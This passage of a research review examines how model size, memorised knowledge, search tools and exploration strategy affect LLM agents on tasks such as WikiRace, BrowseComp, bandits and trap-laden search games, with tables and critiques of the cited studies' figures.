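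*Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation*, by Margiotta, Croce and Basili, tested memory separately from the choice of links by having models play the same games in two ways. In one, the model wrote out a whole route without seeing any links. In the other, it saw the links on each page and chose one at a time. The 120 games came from a public website, with 30 at each of four difficulty levels based on how often people solved them. The table gives the number of games solved out of 30.

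| Share of people who solved the game | GPT-4.1-mini, from memory | GPT-4.1, from memory | GPT-4.1-mini, links shown | GPT-4.1, links shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75% | 14 | 17 | 26 | 30 |
| 25–50% | 9 | 6 | 22 | 27 |
| 1–25% | 1 | 1 | 12 | 27 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 5 | 24 |

When the models worked from memory, GPT-4.1 was not clearly better than the mini version at any level, although the lowest scores were too close to zero to compare the two. When the models could see the links, GPT-4.1's lead grew from 4 games to 19, which is hard to explain by saying that it remembered more routes.

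In every game that GPT-4.1-mini lost with the links shown, it chose a page that the current page didn't link to. This is an execution error, and a longer route gives more chances to make it, so better planning isn't the obvious explanation for the growing gap. LLM-WikiRace makes this error harder to commit by asking for a link's number, which may be one reason why the log-odds gap between the GPT-5 models stayed flat while the gap involving GPT-4.1-mini grew.

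### Going round in circles

Ziomek and colleagues count a loop whenever a model visits any page more than once. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of hard games and solved only 10% of those, but it solved every hard game in which it didn't loop. These percentages must cover all 100 hard games, because they combine to give its overall score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games, and the researchers report in one place that it solved 1% of those and in another that it solved 12%. Only the 12% figure is consistent with its overall score of 18%.

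They also read a much smaller sample of 18 games for each of these two models, half successes and half failures. Both models usually began sensibly by heading for a broad page with many links, such as "France". They nearly always detected when they were looping, but often carried on. In the search for Rojhuwas, Gemini 3 reached the right district within seven moves, then spent most of its remaining moves going back and forth between the pages for two nearby towns, Bawal and Rewari. It had identified the village's location but tried too few of the surrounding pages to find the one that linked to it.

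Models that looped more won fewer games, almost one for one. Ziomek and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models fail to replan. But a failed game always lasts 30 moves and a successful one can end after four, so models have more time to revisit pages in games they fail. How often models recover from loops is better evidence. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of medium games, but Kimi scored higher because it got out of loops more often, going on to solve 29% of those games compared with Llama's 17%.

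A simple rule in the harness can prevent loops without a larger model. In *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace*, Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues (2025) tested a small embedding model on part of Wikipedia with a limit of 5,000 clicks. It reached the target in three of ten games. When the harness kept it from revisiting pages, it succeeded in all ten, averaging 155 clicks. Two larger embedding models also won all ten but needed 189 and 202 clicks. Ten games are too few to rank the three models, and the limit was so generous that random clicking won nine. Even so, avoiding visited pages helped the small model far more than extra size could have. LLM-WikiRace lists the visited pages in the prompt but leaves it to the model to avoid them.

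### Training a small model to choose links

Ziomek and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could make up for small size. They trained the 7B base version of Qwen2.5, which had not had the usual post-training, on 1,000 pairs of pages two to six links apart. In each exercise, the model chose one link from a list and earned a reward only if that link was the closest to the target.

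| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5% | 1.3% | 0% |
| After 100 training steps | 41.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| After 300 training steps | 67.5% | 4.6% | 0% |

On easy games, the trained model caught up with Llama 8B but stayed 17 points behind Llama 70B. More than half of the improvement may be nothing special to this training, because the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 49% of easy games. It also solved 4% of medium games, about the same as the specially trained model. (Ziomek and colleagues write that they ensured overlap between the training pairs and the easy or medium games, which is probably a slip for "no overlap". If it isn't, some of the gain could be memorisation.)

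Training may still help on hard games, despite the scores of 0%. A rise from 0% to 2% could easily go unseen in 100 games, and the pages in each training pair were at most six links apart. The method also rewarded each click separately, so the model could learn which link looked best from a given page but got no practice recovering from its own bad moves, such as when that link had already led it back to the same page. Ziomek and colleagues suggest training over several moves as the next step.

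## What larger models know and what search tools replace

In LLM-WikiRace, models could not look anything up, so a model that had not learned where Sječevac is had to guess. Most search agents can search for the name. If larger models do better mainly because they have memorized more facts, a good search tool should remove much of their lead.

### Why larger models remember more facts

Facts take up space in a model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. A model might work out that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, but choosing among those 500 or so years takes about 9 bits of information (2^9 = 512) that no reasoning can supply, so the model has to store them in its parameters. Earlier experiments measured a capacity of roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7B model has room for 14 billion bits and a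 70B model for 140 billion, though language and reasoning skills take up some of that space.

Li tested 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,311 factual questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Even small models learn the most common facts because they appear on so many pages, but each step towards rarer facts requires a much larger model.

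For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained only 41%. Such a model can therefore store a lot of knowledge relative to the compute needed to run it. Newer models did not store significantly more knowledge than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly at reasoning.

This relationship comes partly from how Li made the test. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped any that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Knowledge also depends heavily on things other than size. The 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3 knew about as much as typical models roughly four times their size, which may be why Llama 3.3 matched Gemini 3 in its knowledge of Wikipedia links.

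Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, avoided these problems by training their own models, with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Within each of nine computing budgets, a larger model had to train on less text, as in the Chinchilla experiments. They looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers to nine sets of knowledge questions and ten sets of programming tasks. Larger models trained on less text than the usual scaling law recommends did best on the knowledge questions, while smaller models trained on more text did best on programming.

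The training text might have caused this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to more than 80%. More text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But at equal shares, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and the best size for knowledge rose faster. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress. They ran this check only at the smallest budget, because repeating it at every budget would have required training more than 1,000 further models.

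The result suggests that more training text makes up for small model size better in some skills than in others. If choosing a search query is more like programming than answering trivia, a small model could learn to search well and still know much less than a large one. But Roberts and colleagues did not test search, and they used code as a stand-in for reasoning in general.

### How a remembered answer shortens a search

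As Tang and colleagues suggested, a model can guess an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. In the footbridge example, the model needs to read two or three pages to confirm its guess, no matter how many links separate the engineer from the town.

Recall can therefore look like skill at long searches. Suppose a model remembers the answer to a share k of the questions and always manages to confirm it. It answers the rest by searching, and succeeds on a share q of those. Its success rate is

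k + (1 − k)q

The table applies this to two models that search equally well, a large one that remembers 40% of the answers and a small one that remembers 20%.

| Success when the model has to search (q) | Small model | Large model | Gap in points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 94% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 28% | 46% | 18 | 0.8 |

The large model's lead grows by both measures as searches get harder, even though it is no better at searching. The lead would grow less in practice if questions that need long searches are also about obscure things, because both models would then remember fewer of the answers.

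*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested how much six recent models remember by giving them the questions from BrowseComp and three other benchmarks without any tools. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. These closed-book scores averaged 38.9%, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions.

With search, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% of BrowseComp questions and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8%, a difference of about 3 points. Without search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved only 20.4%, 24 points below MiniMax M2.5, even though it is the larger model, with 1.6 trillion total parameters against 230 billion. Closed-book scores on BrowseComp evidently depend on more than size. Some models' training data may have been closer to the benchmark's questions, and working out a name from vague clues takes reasoning as well as memory.

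In a second test, Fan and colleagues let agents search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the correct answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. The agents averaged 26.1% when answering from memory, without tools, and 6.2% when using this search. Kimi K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%, and MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, less than a fifth of its score without tools.

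Fan and colleagues conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and that they drop correct guesses when they find no support. The scores do show that agents lost many answers they could have given from memory. However, dropping an unsupported guess is partly reasonable. On the real web, an agent that searches repeatedly and finds no evidence has good reason to doubt its guess, and in this study some of the documents pointed to wrong answers.

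The agents' queries are more direct evidence of guessing. More than half were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. Not all of these queries were guesses at the answer, because a model also needs its own ideas about where to look. But when a search returned supporting evidence, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

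### Questions too recent to remember

A larger model's lead on BrowseComp could therefore come partly from recall. To reduce this effect, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and they left out widely reported events. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. People who could use a search engine solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a sample from BrowseComp, so the new questions are probably not much harder to answer by searching.

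All eleven models scored 14 to 36 points lower on the new questions. The table shows the scores of the seven open-weight models, each averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Total parameters | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 62.4% | 31.7% | 31 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30 |
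| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34 |
| GLM-5.0 | 744 billion | 59.0% | 28.5% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 51.4% | 37.6% | 14 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32 |

The gap between the best and worst open-weight models shrank from 16.6 points to 10.3. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that recall had exaggerated the differences between models. But the gap shrank only because DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last place to second. Without that model, it would have grown slightly, from 9.0 points to 10.3.

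The rankings on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp still had a correlation of 0.74, so The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* goes too far in concluding from the new order that a place on an older leaderboard mostly reflects knowledge. Size predicts neither ranking well. The largest open-weight model came first on the new questions and the smallest came last, but the models differ in so many other ways that this could be a coincidence.

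### The same tasks with invented names

New questions stop a model from recalling the answers, but they also cover different subjects. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tasks the same and changes only the names. It uses two versions of a small encyclopaedia of about 6,300 linked pages. One version has the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much it gains from knowing the real world.

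Gu and colleagues tested models on questions that combine two to four facts, with either real or invented names. Without documents, the models had an F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, of about 20 with real names and close to zero with invented ones. When given the right pages along with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the invented names did not make the questions harder to understand.

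Giving the models a search tool did not remove the advantage of real names. When GPT-5-mini could search only once before answering, its advantage from real names grew by 4.0 points. When it could alternate between reasoning and searching, the advantage shrank by 5.2 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's shrank by 10.3. The advantage persisted partly because the tool relied on a language model to index the pages, and it found the right pages less often when the names were unfamiliar.

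Gu and colleagues also had agents play a version of WikiRace on the two encyclopaedias. When agents saw only the titles of links, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and two Kimi K2 models were each about 30 percentage points higher with real names. In 48% of its steps, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page. In one game, an agent trying to reach Brussels headed for Ghent because it knew both were in Belgium. Letting GPT-5-mini read the pages reduced its advantage with real names by 9.3 percentage points.

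Familiar names gave an advantage of about 20 points to both gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B. The figures are rounded, but the larger model does not appear to have gained much more.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) also used invented worlds for training. A program generated fictional people, their relationships and a short article about each person. It also wrote questions with up to seven hops, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Since none of these people exist, an agent has to search for the answers. Kabra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four small models on about 55,000 such questions, then tested them on other benchmarks. The table shows F1 scores for the two Qwen2.5 models.

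| Benchmark | 3B before training | 7B before training | 3B after training | 7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.1 | 44.2 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 17.7 | 23.6 | 34.6 | 39.1 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 9.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 40.6 |
| FRAMES (2 to 15 hops) | 12.6 | 16.2 | 27.4 | 35.4 |

After training, the 7B model led the 3B model by 6.4 points with invented names and 4.5 points with real ones. Stored facts are useless when the names are invented, so they cannot explain that lead. The larger model must have been better at searching or at using what it found. Before training, the 3B model scored 7.8 points higher with real names than with invented ones. The training almost removed this gap, but training the same model on real questions, many of which it could partly answer from memory, increased it to about 11 points.

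Both Qwen models learned to increase their searches roughly in line with the number of hops. Llama 3.2 3B searched more as questions got longer, but only up to a point, and Phi-4-mini did not adjust at all. Kabra and colleagues suggest that only sufficiently capable models learn to adjust. Size can't explain the differences, because three of the four models have between 3 and 4 billion parameters and each of those three behaved differently.

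### How far a search tool makes up for size

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to search Wikipedia, then tested them on Bamboogle, a set of about 125 questions that each combine two facts. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank as size increased. The paper suggests that search agents depend less on stored knowledge than ordinary language models do, because they can look things up.

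The shape of one curve is weak evidence for this conclusion. The scaling law for text also has diminishing returns, so finding them in search does not show that search is different. The slowdown seems to begin only at larger model sizes. In the detailed results for the same training method, the 3B, 7B and 14B models scored 30.7%, 41.1% and 51.6% on Bamboogle, with no sign of flattening.

Their experiments with different search tools are better evidence that a tool can replace knowledge. They trained the 7B model separately with each tool and tested it on seven sets of questions.

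| Search tool | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 49.4% | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| Keyword matching | 60.7% | 32.2% | 35.2% |
| Matching by meaning | 63.8% | 45.7% | 43.0% |

The agent that received random passages soon stopped searching, so its scores roughly show what the model knew. It answered half of the TriviaQA questions, and the best search tool added 14 points. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the best tool added 28 points. Switching from keyword matching to matching by meaning raised the average score by 8 points, while the best 7B agent was only 4.5 points ahead of the best 3B agent. Jin and colleagues' trained 7B agent scored 56.0% on Bamboogle with Google, higher than any of their 14B agents scored with the Wikipedia tool. A company with a weak search tool might gain more by improving it than by paying for a model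 twice the size.

Small models can also fail for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. With one training method, the 7B model led the 3B model by 12.8 points when they were rewarded only for correct answers. Adding a small reward for writing searches and answers in the required format cut the lead to 4.5 points, so much of the 3B model's disadvantage had come from not using the search tool properly. With a second training method, the lead was 3.8 points with or without the extra reward.

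*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) narrowed a similar gap. During training, its method asks the model for a provisional answer after each search and penalises further searches once that answer is correct. On six sets of questions, the 3B model averaged 44.3% and the 7B model 48.0%, compared with 32.9% and 46.8% for an earlier method, Search-R1. The two AutoSearch models scored almost the same on PopQA, but the 7B model led by 9 points on Bamboogle, a difference of only about 11 questions. On two larger sets of multi-step questions, it led by 2 to 3 points, no more than on most of the single-fact sets.

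Before training their own agents, Sun and colleagues prompted Qwen models to make a fixed number of searches for each Bamboogle question. The 7B model did best with two searches and the 14B model with three, and further searches lowered their accuracy. The 3B model was still improving at the largest number tested. The 3B result fits the idea that a small model can make up for some of its weakness with extra searches. But the best number does not simply fall as models get larger, since it was higher for the 14B model than for the 7B model.

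Most of these questions need only a few searches, and the tool returns passages that are close to the query. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on easy questions whose facts are hard to find. It splits arithmetic problems from GSM8K into a question and the facts needed to answer it, then stores each fact as a separate document in one database, which holds 32,315 documents from 7,323 problems. An agent sees only a question, such as how much someone spent in total, and has to work out which facts are missing and find them. A typical problem needs about four documents, and each search returns five.

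| Model | Correct answers | Found every relevant document | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 24% | 5.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 17% | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 8% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19% | 19% | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 9% | 2.1 |

GPT-5 scored about 33 points lower when it had to search for the documents than when they were all in its prompt, and some models lost up to 80 points. Recall may have helped a little, since GSM8K is public and GPT-5 answered some questions correctly without having all the documents for them. But general knowledge is of little use for finding facts about fictional people, such as how much one of them spent on flour.

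The two Llama models offer the closest comparison by size. Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters as Scout but the same number of active parameters, and it solved 20% of the problems, compared with about 13% for Scout. Size explains much less of the difference between models from different developers. DeepSeek-V3 has almost three times as many parameters as Qwen3-235B but did no better, probably because it often answered without searching.

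Stopping early only partly explains the weaker models' poor results. When Zhu and colleagues told Kimi K2 and the Llama models to continue each time they tried to stop, the models' accuracy rose only slightly, whereas GPT-5 gained much more from additional rounds. The weaker models had the same tool and enough time to use it, but they did not choose searches that found the missing facts.

Search tools let small models catch up when they mainly lack a fact and the question makes clear what to search for. In the experiments with Qwen2.5, a 3B model with good training and a good tool came within about 5 points of a 7B one. The 7B model's lead in the renamed world suggests that size also helps modestly with the searching itself over this range. For longer searches, where an agent must first discover what it is missing, the large differences on GSM-Agent are mostly between models that differ in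 training as well as size.

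## Whether larger models try more options in controlled tests

An agent can miss what it needs, as the weaker models did on GSM-Agent, without doing any single step badly. Suppose one of 100 boxes contains a prize and an agent may open a box 100 times. If it never opens the same box twice, it always finds the prize. If it picks a box at random each time, it opens some boxes repeatedly and others never, and its chance of finding the prize is

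1 − (99/100)^100 = 63%

Both agents open boxes perfectly, and neither knows where the prize is. They differ only in coverage, the share of options an agent tries at least once. When the prize is equally likely to be in any box, an agent's success rate equals its average coverage.

More tries help only while the agent keeps trying new boxes. With 200 tries, the random agent's chance of success rises to 87%, but an agent that keeps returning to the same 40 boxes stays at 40% however many tries it makes.

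When an agent misses a page on the web, it is hard to tell whether the agent explored too little, knew too little or misread something. Researchers therefore test exploration in artificial tasks where stored knowledge helps little and actions are simple, such as naming a button.

### Buttons with unknown rewards

The standard test is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each option gives a reward that varies around its own average, which the player doesn't know. The player tries to collect as much reward as possible in a fixed number of turns, and has to use some turns to learn about the options and the rest to choose the best one.

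*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on a task that gave them 50 presses to use on a set of coloured buttons. When the models wrote out some reasoning before each press, the 2B model tried 40% of 10 buttons on average, and the 9B and 27B models both tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. With 20 buttons, the larger models tried only 45%, even with reasoning.

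Fifty presses are more than enough to try each of 20 buttons once. Even an agent pressing at random would, on average, try over 99% of the buttons when there are 10 and 92% when there are 20. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and then favoured the best one they had found.

The larger models led the 2B model by 25 points with 10 buttons. Their lead with 20 buttons can only be roughly bounded, because Schmied and colleagues give no exact figure for the 2B model. The larger models went from trying 6.5 buttons to trying 9, or 45% of the 20. If the 2B model still tried four, its coverage fell to 20% and the lead stayed at 25 points. If it tried eight, its coverage stayed at 40% and the lead shrank to 5 points. If its count grew in the same proportion as the larger models' count, the lead was about 17 points.

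Low coverage can be reasonable in this game, because the reward from every press counts. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB, a standard program that tries every option once and then favours options that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game's short length, since UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each button once. In most searches only the final answer counts, so leaving an option untried does more harm.

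The small and large models also stopped exploring for different reasons. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, the 2B model chose it up to 96% of the time, even if another had paid better. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time. The 2B model's behaviour resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but here greater size removed most of the problem. The 27B model was still greedy, meaning that it preferred the best button so far to one it hadn't tried.

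The 27B model often chose greedily even when it had worked out which button to press. Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out the UCB calculation before each press, and it identified the right button 87% of the time. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time.

Training made up for much of the size difference. Reinforcement learning on the game raised the 2B model's coverage by 12 points with 10 buttons and 13 points with 20. Adding a bonus for each untried button raised coverage after training from 50% to 70%, apparently also in the 2B model. That was higher than the untrained 27B model's coverage. When Schmied and colleagues doubled the reasoning the 2B model could write before each press, from 256 to 512 tokens, its results after training matched those of the trained 9B model. The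 most effective fix was a rule in the harness that made the agent press every button once, and with it the 27B model almost matched UCB.

### What the options are called

When Schmied and colleagues labelled the options with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model's coverage rose from 65% to almost 90% with 10 options and from 45% to 60% with 20. Numbers have an obvious order, which may make it easier to go through them all. With 10 options, changing the labels raised the 27B model's coverage about as much as going from 2B to 9B had with colours.

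*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested the effect of labels with three options. It scored the reward an agent missed from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). When the labels were random strings, Qwen3-32B scored 0.16, almost the same as the UCB algorithm's 0.15. When the best option was called "Lowest" and the worst "Highest", Qwen's score rose to 0.79 because it kept choosing the option with the promising name. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was misled much less, scoring 0.27. Models also explored more when all the rewards were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same.

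Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models are useful for exploring large sets of options with meaningful names, because they can suggest which ones to try. Web agents usually have such names to work with, since link titles carry information. Bandit tests with meaningless labels don't measure this advantage, which probably grows with a model's knowledge. A larger model could therefore choose better links to try first without trying more links.

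### Three searches with traps

In a bandit, the agent sees a short list of everything it can do. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three larger search tasks in which only the best result counts, so an agent loses nothing by exploring. Each task contains a trap, a mediocre solution that is easy to find.

In HillSearch, an agent searches a hidden curve between 0 and 10. Each query gives the curve's height at a point the agent chooses. One version has seven low, fairly wide hills and one very narrow peak at least four times as high as any of them. An agent that finds a low hill may use its remaining queries to climb it.

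In TreeSearch, every point of a branching tree has a hidden value, and the agent can query only points next to ones it has already seen. In the main version, three of the six branches from the root are traps. A trap starts at 2, rises by 1 a step for six steps and then hardly rises, reaching about 16 after some 40 points. A good branch starts at 1 but rises by 4 a step, reaching 45 after 12 points. The second point is enough to tell them apart, since it is worth 3 in a trap and 5 in a good branch. An agent could query two points in every branch and then follow a good one to its end in 22 queries.

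In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which is met only when four particular switches are all set correctly. Getting three right doesn't add to the count, so changing one switch at a time doesn't show whether the agent is getting closer. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition.

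JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with a simple program for each task. For HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point. For TreeSearch, it picks points at random but favours those that follow a high value. For MaxSatSearch, it spends half its queries on random settings and then changes one switch at a time in the best of them. The table shows each model's score with 36 queries as a share of the program's score. (The second HillSearch column is worked out from the published scores.)

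| Model | HillSearch | HillSearch, second version | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 68% | 80% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 59% | 68% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 43% | 56% | 74% | 73% |
| GPT-5 mini | 90% | 78% | 71% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 47% | 62% | 88% |

No model in the table matched the simple program on any task. The effect of size depended on the task. In the GPT-5 family, the larger models did better on MaxSatSearch and worse on TreeSearch. GPT-5 kept its lead over GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-4B in three more versions of MaxSatSearch. On TreeSearch, Qwen3-4B stayed ahead of GPT-5 in two more trees.

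HillSearch provides little evidence about the effect of model size, because GPT-5 was far ahead of Qwen3-4B with the peak in one place but fell behind it when the peak moved. The peak is so narrow that a model that tends to try the same few numbers first could do well on one curve and badly on the next.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size. The sizes of the GPT-5 models are unknown, and the 4B Qwen model tested has no reasoning mode, so its post-training probably differed from the 8B model's. JafariRaviz and colleagues also ran all five models with little or no hidden reasoning, though each model wrote a short reason for every query. When they allowed GPT-5 mini more reasoning, its share of the program's score fell from 90% to 64% on HillSearch, from 71% to 56% on TreeSearch and from 79% to 77% on MaxSatSearch. They did not test the full GPT-5 with more reasoning.

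### Following one branch to the end

JafariRaviz and colleagues examined individual TreeSearch runs by a 7B model, Qwen2.5-7B. It usually looked at a few branches, chose one and followed it to the end regardless of how the values changed. In a trap, this used up nearly all its queries.

GPT-5's scores suggest that it did much the same. An agent that picks one of the six branches at random and follows it down for 36 queries would reach the maximum half the time and a third of the maximum otherwise, averaging 0.67. GPT-5 scored 0.58. Over the three versions of the tree, such an agent would average 0.64, and GPT-5 averaged 0.62. GPT-5 therefore did no better than an agent that ignores the values it sees along the way.

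The harness may have encouraged this. After each query it listed the newly available points, which within a branch means the next point down, and added that the agent could still choose from earlier ones. A model that responds mainly to the latest message will keep going deeper. This doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B did better than GPT-5 with the same messages. One possible explanation is that a trap's first point is worth more than a good branch's, so a model that compares the first values carefully is more likely to choose the trap.

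Larger query budgets helped the models less than they should have. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.71 on TreeSearch with 36 queries and 0.72 with 60. GPT-5 improved from 0.58 to 0.77, but 60 queries are enough to reach the end of a trap and then the end of a good branch, so it could have improved this much without turning back any earlier. Over the four versions of MaxSatSearch, going from 36 to 48 queries raised the simple program's average score by 0.08 and the averages of GPT-5 and Qwen3-4B by only 0.02 each. GPT-5 kept its large lead on this task but gained no more from the extra queries than Qwen3-4B did.

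It is unknown whether the lead changes with difficulty. JafariRaviz and colleagues varied the width of the peak, the share of good branches and the number of switches in the repeated condition, but they tested only Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse than the simple programs across the range.

### Why several short runs beat one long run

Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result often helped a great deal. In theory, one agent could make all the same queries in a single run and do at least as well, so the gain shows that the models used single runs poorly.

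On TreeSearch, the effect is almost exactly what you would expect from an agent that follows a random branch to the end. The second column of the table gives that agent's score, calculated from the task's rules, and the other columns give the models' actual scores with 36 queries in total.

| Runs | Random branch, followed to the end | GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 36 queries | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
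| 2 runs of 18 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 3 runs of 12 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 4 runs of 9 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

With three runs, the chance that all of them choose a trap is one in eight, and 12 queries are just enough to finish a good branch. With four runs, each agent has to stop before the end of the branch, so the scores drop again. The best split therefore depends on how deep the target is, which a real search agent doesn't know in advance.

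JafariRaviz and colleagues also explain the gain more generally. Let q(x) be the chance of success with a share x of the full budget. Splitting that budget among p runs helps if

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

The left side is the chance that at least one of the short runs succeeds. They assume that the success rate grows more slowly than the budget, and show that splitting the budget then helps when q(x) is low but not when it is high. For example, if the success rate grows with the square root of the budget, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time in one full run succeeds 7.1% of the time with half the budget, and two such runs give it a 13.6% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in one full run drops to 86.8% if it splits its budget in two.

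Weak models should therefore gain more from splitting than strong ones, and on MaxSatSearch they did. Splitting 48 queries into four short runs raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.45 to 0.63, while GPT-5's score barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.76. GPT-5's lead shrank from 0.33 to 0.13.

A fresh start may also help in web search, since restarts and repeated attempts both raised scores on LoHoSearch. But the repeated attempts increased the total amount of searching, whereas JafariRaviz and colleagues kept it fixed.

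### Separating exploration from the use of what is known

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that larger models explore more. In its main task, Treasure Rooms, an agent moves through doors in a grid of rooms and picks up balls worth 1 to 10 points. An episode ends when the agent has picked up three balls or run out of moves, and it has just enough moves to reach the furthest room. The agent plays the same grid for 20 episodes, returning to the start each time, with a record of everything it has done. Its instructions are to gather information that will help it earn more.

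Points alone are a poor measure of exploration, since an agent that checks an unknown corridor may give up points to do so. Grams and colleagues therefore calculate the best score an agent could get using only what it has discovered so far, and divide the lost reward into two parts:

lost reward = (best possible − best from what it has discovered) + (best from what it has discovered − actual score)

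The exploration gap is the reward an agent loses because it lacks information, and the exploitation gap is the reward it loses by not using the information it has. In one of the paper's examples, the best possible score is 15 and an agent earns 9, the most it can get from what it knows. In the next episode it tries a new route and earns only 3, but it discovers a way to earn 12. Its lost reward doubles from 6 to 12, while its exploration gap halves from 6 to 3.

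The table shows coverage for three grid sizes and the two gaps in the last episode, as shares of the best possible score, averaged over the grids.

| Model | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 45% | 23% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64% | 50% | 36% | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 40% | 26% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 59% | 48% | 31% | 0.40 | 0.28 |
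| Mistral Large 123B | 83% | 87% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Random moves | 79% | 73% | 56% | 0.32 | 0.53 |

In both families, larger models covered more of every grid. The exploitation gaps hardly differ with size, so the larger models' advantage comes almost entirely from finding more. Gemma 2 9B discovered little but used it well, so its score alone doesn't show how little it discovered. Only Mistral Large covered more than an agent moving at random, though the random agent earned very few points.

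Grams and colleagues report a strong correlation across eleven models between exploration and scores on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU test), not parameter count. Larger models tend to score higher, but the Mistral models differ in release as well as size. Comparing the two Gemma models comes closest to a fair test of size.

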